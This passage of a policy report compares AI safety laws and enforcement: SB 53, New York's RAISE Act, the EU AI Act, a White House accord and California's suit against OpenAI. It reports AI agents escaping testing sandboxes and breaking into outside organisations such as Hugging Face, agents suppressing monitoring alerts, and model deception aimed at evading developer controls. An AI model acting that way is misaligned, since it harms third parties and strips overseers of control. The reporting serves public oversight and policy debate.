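| California's SB 53 | To the public: a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. To the state: summaries of risks from internal use, and critical safety incidents within 15 days | The attorney general can sue, but the law requires no audit | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | To the public: a safety framework. To the state: safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
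| Illinois's SB 315 | To an independent auditor: the evidence for a yearly audit | The auditor | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | To the EU's AI Office: technical documents, a risk report on each model, and serious incidents. To the public: a summary of the training content | The AI Office, which can test models or appoint experts to do so | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

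The Code of Practice is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements, while others must show this another way. Signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. They must report the most urgent incidents within two days and others by deadlines of up to 15 days.

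The EU's approach gives officials more information than it gives the public. Developers send their risk reports to the AI Office, and rivals can't read them. Under SB 53, developers publish a framework that anyone, including a rival, can read to look for broken promises, but nobody has to audit it. A company may also redact trade secrets from the framework, although it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full version for five years.

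SB 53 makes it harder to change a promise quietly. A large developer must publish any important change to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. But the company still chooses its own thresholds, so it can comply with the law by following a weak framework. Illinois's audits could reveal whether a company follows its own framework, and they will be more useful if the framework is specific.

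Maximum penalties vary widely. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The EU's limit is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Suppose Example AI has yearly sales of $20 billion. It takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, so one Californian fine of that size is unlikely to deter it from a profitable release. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or about 11 days of sales. The EU can also restrict a model's sale, according to *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026). That could cost Example AI far more than the fine.

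### Incidents and insiders

The usefulness of incident reports depends on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model also counts if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

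That wording matters in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a hacking test and caused no reported injuries. OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report the attack to the state, and the state could reply that the agents' deception went well beyond the test. A definition that also covered any unauthorised access to an outsider's computers would avoid this dispute.

SB 53 also protects staff whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. The protection applies when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who can investigate it. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for these reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower protection has also covered people who report breaches of the AI Act.

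SB 53 protects employees who report concerns to listed recipients, which do not include outside assessors such as METR. Other laws might protect an engineer who shared a concern with an assessor, but the engineer would need a lawyer to find out. The dispute over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR shows why this matters. Legislators could add assessors to the list, at least when the developer has already agreed to give them access.

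Utah considered a similar law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have required public safety plans, given companies 15 days to report incidents, and let whistleblowers sue. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it.

### The EU's first requests

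The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August 2026 that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models. The Commission did not name the companies. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026), Virkkunen said the Commission had not asked every provider because it was already in close contact with some.

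In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says officials had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

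On 24 November the Commission received replies to its requests for information, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings to begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

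The companies may have a legal defence because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during testing. But Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies.

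If the exemption covers everything before release, the EU could do little about a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own staff, even if that model hacked a hospital in Germany. But if Article 55 fully covers development, the AI Office could ask for evidence about training runs the public doesn't know about.

Staffing also limits the AI Office. Only 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety when Agence Europe reported the figures. If those 40 were divided equally among 30 companies, each company would get little more than one person, while METR has six people at Anthropic alone. The AI Office can get help by commissioning independent evaluations, which can include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

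### The White House Accord

The United States government chose a much lighter approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it expects from companies with frontier models:

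1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

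The design is sensible because three other groups could notice a fault that the team running a monitor overlooks, and the board hears about it from people who did not build the monitor.

However, the accord leaves the choice of auditor to the company. It also doesn't specify a method, require the auditor to publish anything, or set a penalty for a company that ignores it. Example AI could hire a friendly consulting firm for two weeks, ask it to check one monitor out of ten, and keep the report secret. It could then announce that an independent auditor had assessed its controls, and a rival would have no way to tell how little the auditor had seen.

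Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but called it only "a start". According to the accord's text, laws or regulations may eventually follow.

The accord has had at least some use, since OpenAI presented its November agreements with four assessors as support for its commitments. The accord has no penalties, but if a company tells customers that it follows the accord when it doesn't, a prosecutor could treat that statement as deceptive and use it as evidence in court.

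### California's suit against OpenAI

California is testing a similar argument about OpenAI's statements. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco under two general laws that predate modern AI.

The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure "sandboxes", isolated environments meant to contain them. According to the state, OpenAI broke its own internal policies, removed protections from models during training, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it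 days later.

To prove a statement false, the state has to compare it with what the company did. A claim of constant oversight would be fairly easy to disprove if logs showed that nobody was watching on a particular weekend. A claim that safeguards were "appropriate" would be harder to disprove, because experts could disagree about what was appropriate at the time.

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This claim concerns OpenAI's conduct, so it could succeed even if all of the company's public statements were accurate.

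OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure included in the complaint. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The figure counts losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some incidents could have been minor, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare them without knowing how the company defined a loss of control.

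The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

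Anthropic and Meta have reported similar failures, which supports OpenAI's complaint about being singled out and may help it argue that such failures were hard to prevent. Those reports do not show that OpenAI's own statements were true. A court could also examine the dispute about cooperation by comparing the material subpoenaed with what OpenAI supplied.

The state wants court-ordered changes, the repayment of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted one violation per misled person, and one million people were misled, the two entities' penalties would total $5 billion. The court-ordered changes could matter more than either sum, because a judge could require OpenAI to prove it had made them.

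No court has ruled on any of these allegations. Bonta may also have another way to act, because the agreement that let OpenAI restructure in 2025 included binding security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

Other plaintiffs have used similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging deception about ChatGPT's dangers, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Four campaign groups, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund, prepared an unfair-competition complaint against five developers in November.

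### Does liability teach companies to claim less?

If a company can be penalised for false safety claims, it may make fewer claims. Suppose a detailed statement about monitoring would bring Example AI $1 million in extra business, but its lawyers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the statement is wrong and will cost the company $20 million. The expected cost is $2 million, so publishing the statement would leave Example AI $1 million worse off on average than staying silent.

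If a duty to publish meant that Example AI would certainly have to pay $3 million for staying silent, publishing would be cheaper. Any penalty above $1 million would be enough if it were certain. The company can also reduce the chance of error by checking the statement more carefully, which liability is supposed to encourage.

Developers should stop making some claims. If Example AI has no evidence that its sandbox is secure, customers are better off if it stops advertising the sandbox as secure. The problem is that developers may also drop claims that are probably true and would help outsiders. SB 53 reduces this risk by exempting statements about risks and compliance that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

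But mandatory disclosure won't produce useful claims if a company can satisfy it with a vague document. Example AI could publish its framework on time but replace "we will pause if the model completes 20 per cent of these tasks" with "we will take appropriate steps". To prevent this, the law has to specify what the document must include, such as the tests, the results, the threshold for action, and any changes since the last version. Legal claims like California's nuisance claim are a further safeguard, because a company can't defend itself against them by having stayed silent.

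It's unclear whether liability has already led companies to claim less. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its firm promise to pause, citing competition. But the law required Anthropic to follow its own framework, which would have made it riskier to retain the promise there, so liability may also have played a part.

Voluntary reports about failures can also be used against the companies that publish them. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A rival's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to publish such reports. Regulators could require every developer to report the same kinds of incident, and seek smaller penalties when a company reports promptly and fixes the problem. The reduction shouldn't cover deliberate deception, or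 companies could deceive people knowing that a later confession would reduce the penalty.

### The federal investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, is also investigating the industry for possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported. It had announced no formal action against either company by 4 November, and none had come to light by early December.

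The FTC's investigation also includes METR, whose records could give the FTC evidence that doesn't come from the developers. But if companies expect a regulator to obtain everything they show an assessor, they may show the assessor less. A law that gave regulators direct access to the same company records would give companies less reason to hide them from the assessor.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also helps lead a government task force that has ordered AI companies to report security incidents immediately. According to Infobae, citing Ars Technica, Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed some of these reports. Ferguson has said logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, a company would find it harder to avoid responsibility by describing its agents as rogue.

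### The case against mandates

Even people who want developers to prove their claims may doubt that governments should force them to do it now. Four objections come up most often.

**Methods for auditing AI are immature.** Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued on 1 December that legislators first need to define what an AI audit would measure. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol support his argument. They ran from 11 to over 270 hours, so a law that set a limit of 100 hours would be useless.

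But auditors can already check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether a monitor was switched on. A law can start with those checks and require auditors to state what they could not assess. Illinois's 2028 start date also leaves time to improve auditing methods. If legislators wait until auditors can measure everything, companies will have less reason to pay for better methods.

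One objection is that the rules cost too much. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption, and that no independent group produced the estimate. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models.

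The cost to small firms is a better argument, but California and New York largely avoid that cost by imposing their main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. As a result, a small company with a very dangerous model would face fewer checks.

**Secrets may leak.** Regulators that hold several developers' secrets could attract spies, just as assessors could. They therefore have good reason to inspect the most sensitive material at the developer's premises and keep only their findings. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The risk doesn't justify withholding all evidence from regulators, since developers already let some outside assessors see similar material.

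**State rules may conflict.** Schruers gave the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it, so a company may be unable to obey both. The frontier safety laws mostly duplicate each other, which is a smaller problem. If California gives Example AI 15 days to report an incident and New York gives it 72 hours, the company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Complying would take more work if the states defined an incident differently, and a common form would help.

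Some of the largest developers support tighter rules. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported that the leaders of both companies repeated their calls on 30 November for such rules. They may want protection from less careful rivals, or a single national law that suits them better than several state ones.

### Whether Washington can override the states

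Congress can override state laws by passing a national law (preemption), but by early December 2026 it had not done so for AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the Trump administration has since tried other methods.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state AI laws.

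These efforts can influence states without a court victory. Colorado replaced its law in May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. The Justice Department's suit may not have been the main reason for the change, since the law also had critics within the state. EPIC complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

A June draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered AI companies a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development in exchange for outside verification. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would have required audits of leading developers twice a year. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Fiefia, one of more than 200 state legislators who opposed the freeze.

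The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan proposed keeping stricter state laws and overriding only weaker ones. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Obernolte had not agreed to the change. Trahan's proposal would also add audits for companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

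This approach, known as floor preemption, still requires someone to decide which law is stricter. Suppose the federal law requires incident reports within 72 hours but no audit, while a state allows 15 days and requires an annual audit. The state law is weaker on reporting but stronger on audits. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by having the laws compared one duty at a time, so that both the 72-hour deadline and the state audit would apply.

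Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. At the 1 December debate, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year, and Alan Butler of EPIC did not expect one to be signed in that time. Unless a court intervenes, New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027 alongside California's.
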